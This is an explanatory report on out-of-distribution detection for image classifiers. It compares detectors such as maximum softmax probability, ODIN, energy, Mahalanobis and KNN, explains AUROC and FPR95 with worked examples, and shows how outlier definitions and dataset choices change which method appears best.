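# Comparing out-of-distribution detection methods fairly: datasets, metrics, plots and training procedures

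## What does an out-of-distribution detector do, and how is it tested?

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs unlike those a neural network was trained on. Most research on it concerns image classifiers, which are trained on labelled pictures to assign every new picture to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a widely used dataset of small colour photographs, has ten classes, including airplane, bird and truck. It assigns even a photograph of a house number to one of these ten. An out-of-distribution detector is a check added to the classifier that flags such pictures, so that the surrounding system can disregard the classifier's output. Inputs of the kind the classifier was trained to handle are called inliers, and all others are called outliers.

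The response to a flagged input depends on the application. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) suggests that a diagnosis system should pass the case to a doctor and that a self-driving car should fall back on its other sensors. *Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2019) calls the detector a "supervisor" and says it should redirect the software to a "safe track", a fallback written without machine learning.

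### Why a classifier is confident about unfamiliar inputs

The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities, pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), and the largest of these is usually taken as the classifier's confidence. The probabilities add up to one over the known classes, so none is left for the possibility that the input belongs to no known class. The exponential also turns a lead in the logits into near certainty. For example, with three classes and logits of 7, 1 and 0, the top class gets a probability of 0.997. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports that a classifier of handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91% on random noise.

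Hein and colleagues proved that the problem comes with the architecture of ReLU networks, a very common family. These networks are built from units that output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many convex regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. If an input x is multiplied by a growing factor α, the point αx eventually stays in a single region. From there on, the gap between the largest logit and each of the others grows linearly with α, so the softmax probability of the top class tends to one. The proof requires only that no two classes have the same linear part in that region, and it covers almost every x.

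Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values cannot grow without bound. But multiplying random noise images by a median factor of 8.1 pushed their CIFAR-10 network to 99.9% confidence, and when they forced the scaled images back into the valid pixel range, the network still gave 99.9% of them a confidence above 95%. The effect was milder on ordinary photographs, where the same network averaged a confidence of 0.949 on CIFAR-10 test images and 0.800 on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers from Google Street View. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class to the network to prevent this overconfidence, and proves that, for ReLU classifiers, the extra class dominates the original ones far from the training data.

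### A score and a threshold

A detector can work even if the classifier's confidence is inaccurate as a probability, as long as inliers and outliers tend to get different values. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that they do. Their digit classifier's confidence on noise was 91%, but a randomly chosen digit still got a higher confidence than a randomly chosen noise image about 90% of the time.

Every detector discussed below gives each input a single number, the outlier score, and flags the input if the score reaches a threshold. In this report, a higher score means the input is more likely to be an outlier, but many papers use the opposite sign. Six detectors recur in the literature, and four of them use the classifier's outputs.

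Maximum softmax probability, the method of Hendrycks and Gimpel, uses one minus the largest softmax probability as its outlier score. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits their paper with naming out-of-distribution detection and describes the method as a baseline that remains hard to beat.

*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) introduced ODIN, which takes the same maximum after dividing all logits by a constant, called the temperature, and shifting every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the classifier's confidence. The temperature can be as large as 1,000. The shift tends to raise confidence more for inliers than for outliers, which widens the gap between them.

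Maximum logit uses the negative of the largest logit as the score, without applying a softmax. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) proposed it for classifiers with many classes, because the number of classes does not affect an unnormalised logit. It is still used as a baseline, for example in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues, 2025).

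The energy score combines all the logits into −log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Like maximum logit, it keeps information that the softmax discards. For example, an inlier with logits 12, 6 and 5 and an outlier with logits 7, 1 and 0 both get a softmax confidence of 0.997, because the softmax depends only on differences between logits, but their energies are about −12 and −7. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives a real example, with confidences of 1.0 and 0.99 and energies of −11.19 and −7.11. A single well-chosen pair shows that this can happen, but is little evidence of how often it matters.

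The remaining two detectors use the classifier's internal features, usually the list of numbers that the network computes just before the logits. The Mahalanobis detector computes the mean μ of the training features for each class and estimates a single covariance matrix Σ shared by all classes. Its score is the smallest value of (f(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ) over all classes, where f(x) is the feature vector of the input. Distance from the mean counts for less in directions where the training features vary a lot. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) describes this single-layer form. The original algorithm, from *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018), also perturbs the input, computes a distance at several layers and weights the layers using logistic regression.

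The nearest-neighbour detector, KNN, makes no assumption about the shape of the feature distribution. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun et al., 2022) scales every feature vector to length one and uses the distance from the input to its k-th nearest training example as the score. The detector needs extra memory to store the training features.

*Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) also sorts scoring methods by whether they use outputs or features. Methods differ, too, in whether they change how the classifier is trained. All six detectors above are post-hoc, meaning that they work on an already trained classifier without changing its weights. In *OpenOOD*, a benchmark and code library for the field, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) note that post-hoc detectors are easy to add and work with many architectures and training losses.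 Other methods change the training, such as outlier exposure, which trains the network to assign similar probabilities to all classes on a collection of outliers. Any number of post-hoc detectors can share one classifier, so that differences in their results come from the detectors, whereas a training method produces its own classifier.

### The standard test, step by step

The usual test pairs one inlier dataset with one outlier dataset. A typical pair is CIFAR-10 (inliers) and SVHN (outliers), which Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2022) used to test four networks in *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks*. They trained each network on the CIFAR-10 training images for 200 epochs (passes through the data). Then they computed outlier scores for the CIFAR-10 test images, which were not used in training, and for 10,000 SVHN images. The detector receives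 no information about which dataset an image comes from.

What remains is to measure how well the scores separate the two groups. Here are nine invented scores, far fewer than a real test would have:

- inliers: 0.02, 0.05, 0.10, 0.30, 0.60
- outliers: 0.20, 0.45, 0.60, 0.80

If outliers are the positive class, a true positive is a flagged outlier and a false positive is a flagged inlier. The experimenter lowers the threshold step by step and records the true-positive and false-positive rates at each step.

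| Flag if score is at least | Outliers flagged (true positive rate) | Inliers flagged (false positive rate) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1 of 4 (25%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |
| 0.60 | 2 of 4 (50%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| 0.45 | 3 of 4 (75%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| 0.30 | 3 of 4 (75%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| 0.20 | 4 of 4 (100%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| 0.10 | 4 of 4 (100%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. A perfect detector's curve runs up the left edge to the top-left corner, and the curve of a detector that guesses at random follows the diagonal.

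AUROC is the area under that curve. It equals the probability that a random outlier scores higher than a random inlier, with ties counted as half. The 4 outliers and 5 inliers form 4 × 5 = 20 pairs. The outlier at 0.20 scores higher than three inliers, and the one at 0.45 scores higher than four. The outlier at 0.60 is above four and ties with one, which counts as 4.5, and the one at 0.80 is above all five. The sum is 16.5, so the AUROC is 16.5 / 20 = 0.825. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

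FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold where the true positive rate is 95%, and lower is better. With only four outliers, reaching 95% means catching all of them, and the highest threshold that does so is 0.20. Two of the five inliers also score at least 0.20, so the FPR95 is 40%, which means the system would turn away two in five of the inputs it could have handled. Some papers treat inliers as the positive class, which makes their FPR95 a different quantity.

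Henriksson and colleagues tested maximum softmax probability on the real CIFAR-10 and SVHN images. It had an AUROC of 95.3% and an FPR95 of 12.8% on DenseNet-121, but 88.8% and 26.7% on a wide residual network with 28 layers. By both metrics, ODIN did better than maximum softmax probability on DenseNet-121 and worse on the other three networks.

Far outliers, such as SVHN, differ plainly from the inliers, while near outliers closely resemble them. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet as near outliers for CIFAR-10, since both consist of pictures of objects, and puts SVHN in the far group alongside digits, textures and scenes. Whether a method appears to work can depend on which kind of outlier it is tested on. When Hein and colleagues added noise images to the training of their CIFAR-10 network and pushed its confidence on them towards uniform,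 AUROC rose from 0.850 to 0.978 on SVHN but fell slightly on CIFAR-100, from 0.856 to 0.850.

The benchmark of Zhang and colleagues also gives a sense of how the recurring detectors compare on the same kind of classifier, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The figures are AUROC in percent, averaged over the datasets in each group.

| Detector | Near outliers | Far outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 88.03 | 90.73 |
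| ODIN | 82.87 | 87.96 |
| Maximum logit | 87.52 | 91.10 |
| Energy | 87.58 | 91.21 |
| Mahalanobis, single layer | 84.20 | 89.72 |
| KNN | 90.64 | 92.96 |

The energy score loses almost all of its advantage over maximum softmax probability here. It leads by half a point on far outliers, with a standard deviation of 0.92 between training runs, and trails slightly on near outliers. Results can also differ widely between versions of the same detector. On the same near outliers, the single-layer Mahalanobis detector scores 84.20, while the version that combines several layers scores 60.43.

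ODIN's last place among these six on both groups is harder to reconcile with its original paper. Liang and colleagues reported a lower error than maximum softmax probability on every CIFAR pair they tried. On one DenseNet, with the threshold set to accept 95% of inliers, ODIN wrongly accepted 4.3% of Tiny ImageNet pictures, compared with 34.7% for maximum softmax probability. Their networks, outlier datasets and way of choosing ODIN's settings all differed from those of Zhang and colleagues, so we cannot tell from these results which difference was responsible.

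Anyone who runs even this simple test makes at least six choices on the way, and another paper may make any of them differently:

- What counts as an outlier. House numbers belong to none of CIFAR-10's classes, so that case is easy. Fog is not: Henriksson and colleagues (2019) treat foggy motorway scenes as outliers for a network trained on sunny ones, while Zhang and colleagues keep blurred or otherwise corrupted pictures of known classes among the inliers.
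- Which datasets to use, and which images from them. Henriksson and colleagues (2022) took the first 10,000 images of SVHN's training set.
- The metric, including which class is positive. Yang and colleagues chose the inliers for the first version of OpenOOD, and version 1.5 switched to the outliers.
- The classifier underneath: its architecture, how long it trains and with what settings.
- How to tune the detector. Liang and colleagues picked ODIN's temperature and pixel shift separately for each outlier dataset, using 1,000 images held out from that same dataset. Henriksson and colleagues (2022) tuned once per detector, and Zhang and colleagues set aside validation outliers whose classes do not occur among the test outliers.
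- How many times to train the classifier. OpenOOD's first version reported a single run, and version 1.5 averages three for its CIFAR results.

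## What do different papers mean by "out-of-distribution"?

Suppose a classifier has learned to tell cats from dogs using clear photographs. It then receives a picture of an airplane, a picture of a dog in thick fog, and a clear picture of a dog that it mistakes for a cat. Nearly every paper on out-of-distribution detection counts the airplane as an outlier. Papers disagree about whether the other two pictures are outliers, so the same detector can pass or fail depending on the paper's definition.

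### Neighbouring tasks and their names

*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) brings anomaly detection, novelty detection, open-set recognition, out-of-distribution detection and outlier detection into one framework. These fields developed separately, and small differences between their definitions often confuse readers. The framework doesn't include failure detection, although it uses many of the same scores. For instance, Hendrycks and Gimpel tested maximum softmax probability on both misclassified inputs and outliers.

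| Task | What the training data contains | What the detector must flag |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection | Usually one class, such as intact products of one type | A defect, such as a scratch, or an object of another class |
| Novelty detection | One class | An object of another class |
| Open-set recognition | Several labelled classes | An object of any other class |
| Out-of-distribution detection | Several labelled classes | An object of any other class; in some papers, also a known class under unfamiliar conditions |
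| Failure detection | Several labelled classes | Any input that the classifier gets wrong |

Open-set recognition and out-of-distribution detection usually have the same goal. In the first version of OpenOOD, Yang and colleagues say that the two differ only in how researchers build the test. An open-set test splits one dataset, for example training on six of CIFAR-10's classes and using the other four as outliers. An out-of-distribution test trains on all ten classes and takes outliers from other datasets. Splitting one dataset makes the test harder, because inliers and outliers come from the same source and differ only in content, but it also leaves a very small classification problem. Zhang and colleagues complain that researchers in the two fields develop and compare their methods separately despite the shared goal.

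According to *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection in Computer Vision and Beyond* (2022), some papers use "anomaly", "novelty", "outlier" and "out-of-distribution" interchangeably, while others distinguish them. In that paper's scheme, if horses are the normal class, a zebra is an anomaly and a new breed of horse is a novelty. But *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* defines novelty detection as open-set recognition with a single known class, so if that class is "horse", a new breed of horse is an inlier.

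### A formal definition

Zhang and colleagues could not find a formal definition of out-of-distribution data in earlier work, so they proposed one. It compares two distributions over pairs of an input x and its label y. A distribution D_OOD is out-of-distribution with respect to a reference distribution D_ID if, for every δ between 0 and 1, there is a region R such that

∬_R p_OOD(x, y) dx dy > δ, and ∬_R p_ID(x, y) dx dy < ε for every ε > 0.

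This means some region contains more than a share δ of the outliers' probability and none of the inliers' probability. Since δ can be as close to 1 as we like, the two distributions do not overlap. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a car picture with the label "car", which has zero probability in a dataset of labelled animals.

Because the definition includes labels, a new class always counts as out-of-distribution, even if its pictures look almost exactly like those of a known class. But the detector receives only the picture, not the label.

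The definition also doesn't determine whether the foggy dog is an outlier. It is an inlier if D_ID covers dogs in all weathers, but an outlier if D_ID covers only clear photographs, because it then lies in a region of zero probability. For image classification, Zhang and colleagues use a simpler rule, under which a picture is an outlier if its true label is not one of the training classes. The foggy dog is therefore an inlier.

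### Full-spectrum detection

Most tests don't apply this rule to foggy or blurred images, because their inliers come from the same source as the training data. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) introduced a setting whose inliers also include images of known classes under covariate shifts like these. The detector should accept those images and still flag new classes.

In their ImageNet version, Zhang and colleagues expand the usual inliers with corrupted photographs, artistic renditions such as sketches, and a newly collected set of ordinary photographs. The corrupted set has 10,000 images, sampled from 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity. The outliers stay the same, so any change in the score comes from the added inliers.

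Near-outlier AUROC fell by more than 10 points for most detectors. SHE and GradNorm were both tested on the same ResNet-50. SHE compares the input's features with a stored template for each class, and GradNorm uses the size of a gradient in the classifier's last layer.

| Detector | Standard test, near outliers (AUROC, %) | Full-spectrum test, near outliers (AUROC, %) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 76.02 | 60.79 |
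| SHE | 73.78 | 61.21 |
| GradNorm | 72.96 | 62.70 |

The order of the methods reverses completely. The gaps in the full-spectrum column are under two points and come from a single trained classifier, so the new order is less certain than the general drop. On far outliers, GradNorm scores 83.49 and maximum softmax probability scores 72.32, a much wider gap.

*Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* attributes such drops to detectors relying mostly on covariate shift, although they were designed to find new classes. Relying on covariate shift works for far outliers, which differ from the inliers in both appearance and content, but fails when some inliers also look unusual.

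### Fog as an outlier

Henriksson and colleagues (2019), by contrast, treated foggy images as outliers. Their inliers are simulated images of highway driving in sunshine, and one of their outlier sets consists of the same test images with fog added. Their detector was a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images and can estimate how probable an image is under its training data. Using low probability as the outlier score, the detector separated foggy from sunny images perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.

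A hypothetical example shows what would happen to such a detector in a full-spectrum test. Two detectors score three groups of road pictures: sunny scenes with known objects, an equal number of foggy scenes with known objects, and sunny scenes with an unknown object. The first detector responds mainly to weather. It gives every foggy scene a higher outlier score than any scene with an unknown object, and every scene with an unknown object a higher score than any ordinary sunny scene. The second responds only to content, so fog does not affect its scores, and scenes with an unknown object always score highest.

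| Detector | AUROC if foggy scenes are the outliers | AUROC if foggy scenes are inliers and unknown objects are the outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Responds mainly to weather | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Responds only to content | 0.5 | 1.0 |

In the right-hand column, the weather detector ranks each unknown object above all the sunny inliers and below all the foggy ones, so it scores 0.5. Each detector is perfect in one test and no better than guessing in the other.

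The autoencoder seems closer to the weather detector. Henriksson and colleagues also tested it on urban streets, again with an AUROC of 1, but in their plots urban scenes scored closer to sunny highways than foggy highways did. Fog over an unchanged scene was therefore easier to detect than a different kind of road.

Zhang and colleagues defend their labelling by arguing that a person sorting pictures would not call a dog unknown just because the picture is blurred, and that flagging the picture stops the classifier from answering when it may be right. Henriksson and colleagues say that whether heavy fog should trigger the detector depends on how the normal operating conditions are defined. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) argues for a separate detector for covariate shift, giving the example of a system that runs at night, when the objects are familiar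 but performance is likely to suffer.

Much of this disagreement depends on whether the classifier still works in fog. The highway experiment could not test this because its autoencoder ran without a classifier. The full-spectrum results give some indication for ImageNet, where the classifier's accuracy on inliers was 76.18% in the standard test and 54.35% with the shifted pictures included. A detector that accepted every inlier, as the full-spectrum labels require, would let through a wrong answer almost half the time.

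### Letting the classifier's errors decide

*Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) describes three ways that papers treat covariate-shifted inputs. Some count them all as inliers, some count them all as outliers, and Averly and Chao decide based on the classifier's prediction. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) points out that, under their approach, whether to flag an input depends on the particular classifier.

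Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022) make the same choice in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* and test it on a large scale. Under their definition, a detector should accept an image if the classifier's answer matches the human label and reject it otherwise. This rule covers images of new classes, which the classifier always gets wrong, as well as foggy images and ordinary mistakes.

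They set each detector's threshold so that it accepts 99% of the training images that the classifier gets right. The detection error rate is then the number of correctly classified images rejected plus the number of misclassified images accepted, divided by the number of all test images. They evaluated nine detectors on 45 classifiers and eight test sets. Four of the sets contain only new classes, and the others are the ImageNet validation images and three covariate-shifted sets. These are average error rates in percent for four of the classifiers, and lower is better:

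| Classifier | Maximum softmax probability | Energy | Mahalanobis | KNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 31.83 | 34.07 | 72.99 | 72.95 |
| ResNet-50 | 31.59 | 39.60 | 68.11 | 69.22 |
| NASNetLarge | 33.83 | 62.34 | 25.02 | 26.78 |
| ViT-B16 | 24.85 | 22.27 | 23.38 | 24.27 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that no method consistently beats the maximum softmax probability baseline by a significant margin, and that five years of progress may be overestimated. Their results are stronger evidence that newer methods are inconsistent than that they add nothing. The Mahalanobis detector is almost nine points better than the baseline on NASNetLarge, but its error is more than twice the baseline's on VGG19. The ranking can also change with the threshold. On ResNet-50, ReAct, which limits unusually large feature values, does worse than the baseline at the 99% threshold (34.76 against 31.59, where lower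 is better) but better at 95% (20.92 against 22.14).

Including or excluding misclassified inliers can be enough to reverse a comparison between detectors. With a ResNet-50 and four outlier datasets, maximum softmax probability had an FPR95 27.54 points worse than GradNorm's when all validation images counted as inliers. When Zhu and colleagues kept only the correctly classified images, it was 16.55 points better. This makes sense because the largest softmax probability is low when the classifier spreads probability across several known classes, as it often does for images it misclassifies. The detector therefore tends to flag these images, and the conventional test penalises it for doing so.

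The drawback of this approach is that the labels change with the classifier. Without a detector, a classifier with 76% accuracy on the validation images has an error rate of about 24% on them, and a more accurate classifier has a lower one. Error rates measured with different classifiers therefore reflect the classifiers as well as the detectors. Zhang and colleagues raise a related objection to a benchmark by Galil and colleagues, which uses the classifier and detector under test to group outliers by difficulty, so that each detector is tested on different groups. The labels of Zhu and colleagues do not depend on the detector, so detectors that share a classifier can still be compared.

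Using a single label for all errors also hides their causes. Misclassifying an ordinary dog may require a different remedy from misclassifying a kind of animal absent from the training data. For this reason, *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues for distinguishing kinds of shift, even within the covariate and semantic categories.

### Do the scores measure the right thing?

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual detectors would be unsuitable even if everyone agreed on the labels. A feature-based score measures whether an input's features are far from those of the training data. A logit-based score measures whether the classifier is unsure which known label to assign. Neither score measures whether the input comes from a different distribution.

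Their simplest example for features is a ResNet-18 they trained on airplanes, cats and trucks. It reached 95% accuracy without learning anything that separates cats from dogs, because the task did not require it. When they used dogs as outliers, the features of dogs and cats overlapped almost entirely, and the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.537.

They then tried to measure how much of the problem comes from the features. For several ImageNet classifiers, they trained a linear "oracle" on the features of both inliers and outliers, though a real detector would not have the outliers. Even the oracle made errors on difficult outliers. For the largest model, a vision transformer pre-trained on internet-scale data, its AUROC was still more than 5 points below perfect. Mahalanobis and KNN combine features non-linearly and could in principle find a separation that the linear oracle misses,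 so calling this error irreducible, as they do, is too strong.

Another experiment restricted the Mahalanobis detector to the feature directions that best separated a given outlier dataset from the inliers. AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average, but directions chosen for one outlier dataset made detection worse on others. We therefore can't tell which directions to keep without knowing the outliers.

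Logit-based scores can make inliers look like outliers and outliers look like inliers. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so low classifier confidence is appropriate even though they are inliers. AUROC for separating these photographs from a set of new-class outliers was only about 0.6. The classifiers were also as confident about pictures of striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet class, as about real inliers.

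Estimating the probability of the input directly, as the autoencoder does in the fog test, does not remove the difficulty. By Bayes' rule, the probability that x is an outlier increases with p(x | outlier) / p(x | inlier), and a model of the inliers estimates only the denominator. Li and colleagues illustrate this with two normal distributions of variance 1, one for inliers with mean 0 and one for outliers with mean 2. A perfect model of the inliers gives −2 and +2 the same density, although outliers are far more common at +2. Its AUROC works out at about 0.86. A model centred far to the left fits the inliers badly, but it gives larger values a lower density, and its AUROC is about 0.92.

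One answer is to improve the scores. Because logits contain only the part of the features that the classifier's last layer uses, *CORE* (2026) combines confidence with a score from the remaining part. This may catch outliers that the logits miss, but not dogs whose features are the same as those of cats. Li and colleagues had tested earlier combinations of feature and logit scores, which helped some models on textures but gave no consistent advantage elsewhere.

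A better reply is that an imperfect proxy can still be useful, depending on the task. Li and colleagues acknowledge that maximum softmax probability remains highly competitive and that pre-training on many classes generally helps. If the purpose is to catch the classifier's errors, as Zhu and colleagues propose, uncertainty about the label is close to the right thing to measure. The argument against such proxies is most damaging to claims that a detector will recognise any new class.

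Li and colleagues trained a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and used SNLI, another dataset for the same task, as outliers. With thresholds set to accept 95% of inliers, detectors using the uncertainty scores also accepted over 95% of SNLI examples. Li and colleagues count this as a failure, but SNLI has the same three labels, so under the full-spectrum rule its examples are inliers and the detectors were right to accept them.

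### What a paper has to state

Yang and colleagues say in OpenOOD that the application should determine what "distribution" means. For a reader to identify the task, a paper needs to give at least the following:

- The classes and conditions that the inliers cover. "Highways" and "highways in sunshine" give opposite labels to fog.
- Whether known classes under covariate shift count as inliers, count as outliers or do not appear in the test.
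- Whether inliers that the classifier gets wrong stay in the test, and on which side.
- The kinds of outlier that the detector should catch, since no score is best for all of them.
- What the system does with a flagged input. Handing control to a driver may justify flagging fog, whereas collecting examples of new classes does not.
- The exact classifier and its accuracy on each test set, if its errors determine the labels.

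## How does the choice of test datasets change which method wins?

ODIN beat maximum softmax probability in the original ODIN paper and lost to it in OpenOOD v1.5, but the two tests differed in more than their datasets. *No True State-of-the-Art?* (Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) standardised the training and compared maximum softmax probability, ODIN and Mahalanobis on 16 dataset pairs.

### Three detectors on sixteen pairs

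Tajwar and colleagues trained ResNet-34 classifiers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN for 200 epochs each and ran all three detectors on the same classifiers. The outliers came from those three datasets and four others: CelebA (celebrity faces), STL-10 (objects and animals), Tiny ImageNet and LSUN (scenes). Of the 21 possible combinations, they excluded the three that pair a dataset with itself and two more that have overlapping classes. CIFAR-10 contains nine of STL-10's ten classes, and CIFAR-100 has classes for people, who also appear in CelebA.

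No detector had access to outliers before the test, so ODIN used a fixed temperature of 1,000 and no input perturbation, and Mahalanobis used a single layer. The figures are AUROC in percent, averaged over three runs.

| Inliers | Outliers | Maximum softmax probability | ODIN | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 86.7 | 85.6 | 89.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 95.0 | 95.7 | 95.1 |
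| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 74.3 | 67.6 | 76.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 90.0 | 90.4 | 93.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 93.2 | 94.1 | 94.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 78.1 | 78.5 | 75.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 80.7 | 81.2 | 88.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | STL-10 | 79.4 | 79.8 | 77.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 81.2 | 83.1 | 83.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 82.7 | 84.7 | 86.9 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 95.5 | 95.9 | 96.3 |
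| SVHN | CIFAR-100 | 95.0 | 95.5 | 96.0 |
| SVHN | STL-10 | 95.7 | 96.1 | 96.4 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 96.5 | 97.0 | 97.0 |
| SVHN | Tiny ImageNet | 95.2 | 95.6 | 96.1 |
| SVHN | LSUN | 94.8 | 95.2 | 96.0 |

Mahalanobis comes first on 12 of the 16 pairs and ODIN on three, and they tie on one. Each beats maximum softmax probability on 14 pairs, though not the same 14. Tajwar and colleagues conclude that no method is inherently better than the others. The table supports a weaker claim, that no method wins on every pair, since Mahalanobis wins most pairs and has the highest average (89.9, against 88.5 for ODIN and 88.4 for maximum softmax probability). However, six of Mahalanobis's wins or ties are on SVHN inliers, where it never leads maximum softmax probability by more than 1.2 points.

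Mahalanobis's lead also depended on plenty of training data. When the experimenters used only a tenth of each training set, it beat ODIN on three pairs instead of 12. With CIFAR-100 inliers and LSUN outliers, its AUROC fell from 86.9 to 50.9, about the same as guessing. They attribute this to the covariance matrix, which takes many examples to estimate. But the classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-100 also fell, from 79% to 37%, so poorer features may account for part of the drop.

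### Why geometry can favour either kind of score

Tajwar and colleagues built two two-dimensional toy datasets to show that such reversals do not come from faulty implementations. They compared the softmax confidence of a linear classifier with the distance to the nearest training point on each dataset. Both approaches classify the inliers perfectly.

In the first example, the two known classes are clouds of 100 points centred at (−10, −10) and (−2, −2). The outliers are 40 points around (6.5, 6.5), and each cloud has a standard deviation of 0.5 in both directions. The classifier separates the classes with a straight line, which should pass close to the midpoint between their centres, (−6, −6), about 5.7 units from each.

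The gap between the two logits grows in proportion to the distance from the line, which is also why ReLU networks are overconfident far from their training data. The outliers lie beyond the second class, about 17.7 units from the line. If the gap grew by one per unit of distance, a typical inlier would get a confidence of 0.997 and a typical outlier more than 0.9999999. The classifier assigns every outlier a higher confidence than any inlier, so maximum softmax probability has an AUROC of 0. The distance score has an AUROC of 1 because inliers are close to training points, while the outliers are about 12 units from the centre of the nearest class.

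The second example puts the outliers between the classes. One class has nine points evenly spaced on a circle of radius 2.5 around (−5, −5), plus six stray points near (−0.8, −0.8). The other has 15 points on a circle of the same radius around (8, 8). Ten outliers lie near the origin. Half of the inliers are training data and half are test data.

The classifier's line must now pass between the stray points and the second circle, whose closest edge is near (6.2, 6.2). A line halfway between them is about 3.8 units from the outliers and about 5 from the nearest inliers. The outliers get the lowest confidence, so maximum softmax probability has an AUROC of 1.

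The stray points now make the distance score go wrong. Some of these points are in the training half, and the outliers are only about 1.1 units from the centre of the stray group. A test point on one of the circles is at least 1.0 or 1.7 units from the nearest training point, depending on the circle, and further if its nearest neighbour is also a test point. Many inliers therefore look more unusual than the outliers, and the AUROC is 0.325.

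A different distance score gives an AUROC of 1 on the same data. It averages the distances from a test point to all training points of each class, then takes the smallest average. Averaging over both classes instead gives an AUROC of 0, because the outliers are in the middle.

These examples prove that neither kind of score can win on every dataset pair. They are less useful for explaining the 16 real pairs, since the toy distance score resembles KNN more than Mahalanobis. Mahalanobis's losses with CIFAR-100 inliers would fit a weakness on near outliers, whose features fall among those of the known classes. But with CIFAR-10 inliers and CIFAR-100 outliers, which are also near, it beats maximum softmax probability by three points. OpenOOD v1.5, using a ResNet-18, found Mahalanobis almost four points behind maximum softmax probability on near outliers for CIFAR-10, so the datasets alone don't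 determine which method wins.

### How to make any of the three methods the best

Suppose three papers each test the same three detectors on three of the 16 pairs. All their figures are correct, and these are the averages:

| Pairs in the test (inliers / outliers) | Maximum softmax probability | ODIN | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / CelebA, CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 / STL-10 | 77.3 | 75.3 | 76.3 |
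| CIFAR-10 / SVHN, CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 / STL-10 | 84.2 | 84.7 | 82.7 |
| CIFAR-100 / SVHN, CIFAR-100 / Tiny ImageNet, CIFAR-100 / LSUN | 81.5 | 83.0 | 86.2 |

Each paper has a different winner. Maximum softmax probability has the best average in the first row, although it comes first on none of the 16 pairs. It wins because each of the other two methods does badly on part of that selection.

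This can happen without anyone picking the pairs dishonestly. Someone who develops a method on a few pairs will keep the changes that help on those pairs, and may then report results on the same pairs.

### How much difficulty varies

Zhang, Deng and Zheng (2023), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Detection*, collected 200 outlier datasets from computer vision research and Kaggle to study how to predict a detector's performance without labelled outliers. The collection, Gbench, includes medical images, cracks, butterflies, faces and satellite pictures. With CIFAR-10 inliers, ODIN's AUROC on 150 of these datasets ranged from about 57% to 100%. A test with four or five outlier datasets can therefore make the same detector look almost useless or perfect, depending on which ones are chosen.

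The outlier datasets hardest to tell from CIFAR-10 included faces, monkeys and drones, perhaps because they resemble its cats, dogs and airplanes. Cracks and printed numbers were easy. How hard an outlier dataset is to detect depends on the inlier dataset. Pictures of leaves, for example, were easy to tell from CIFAR-10 but very hard to tell from Clothing1M, a dataset of clothes.

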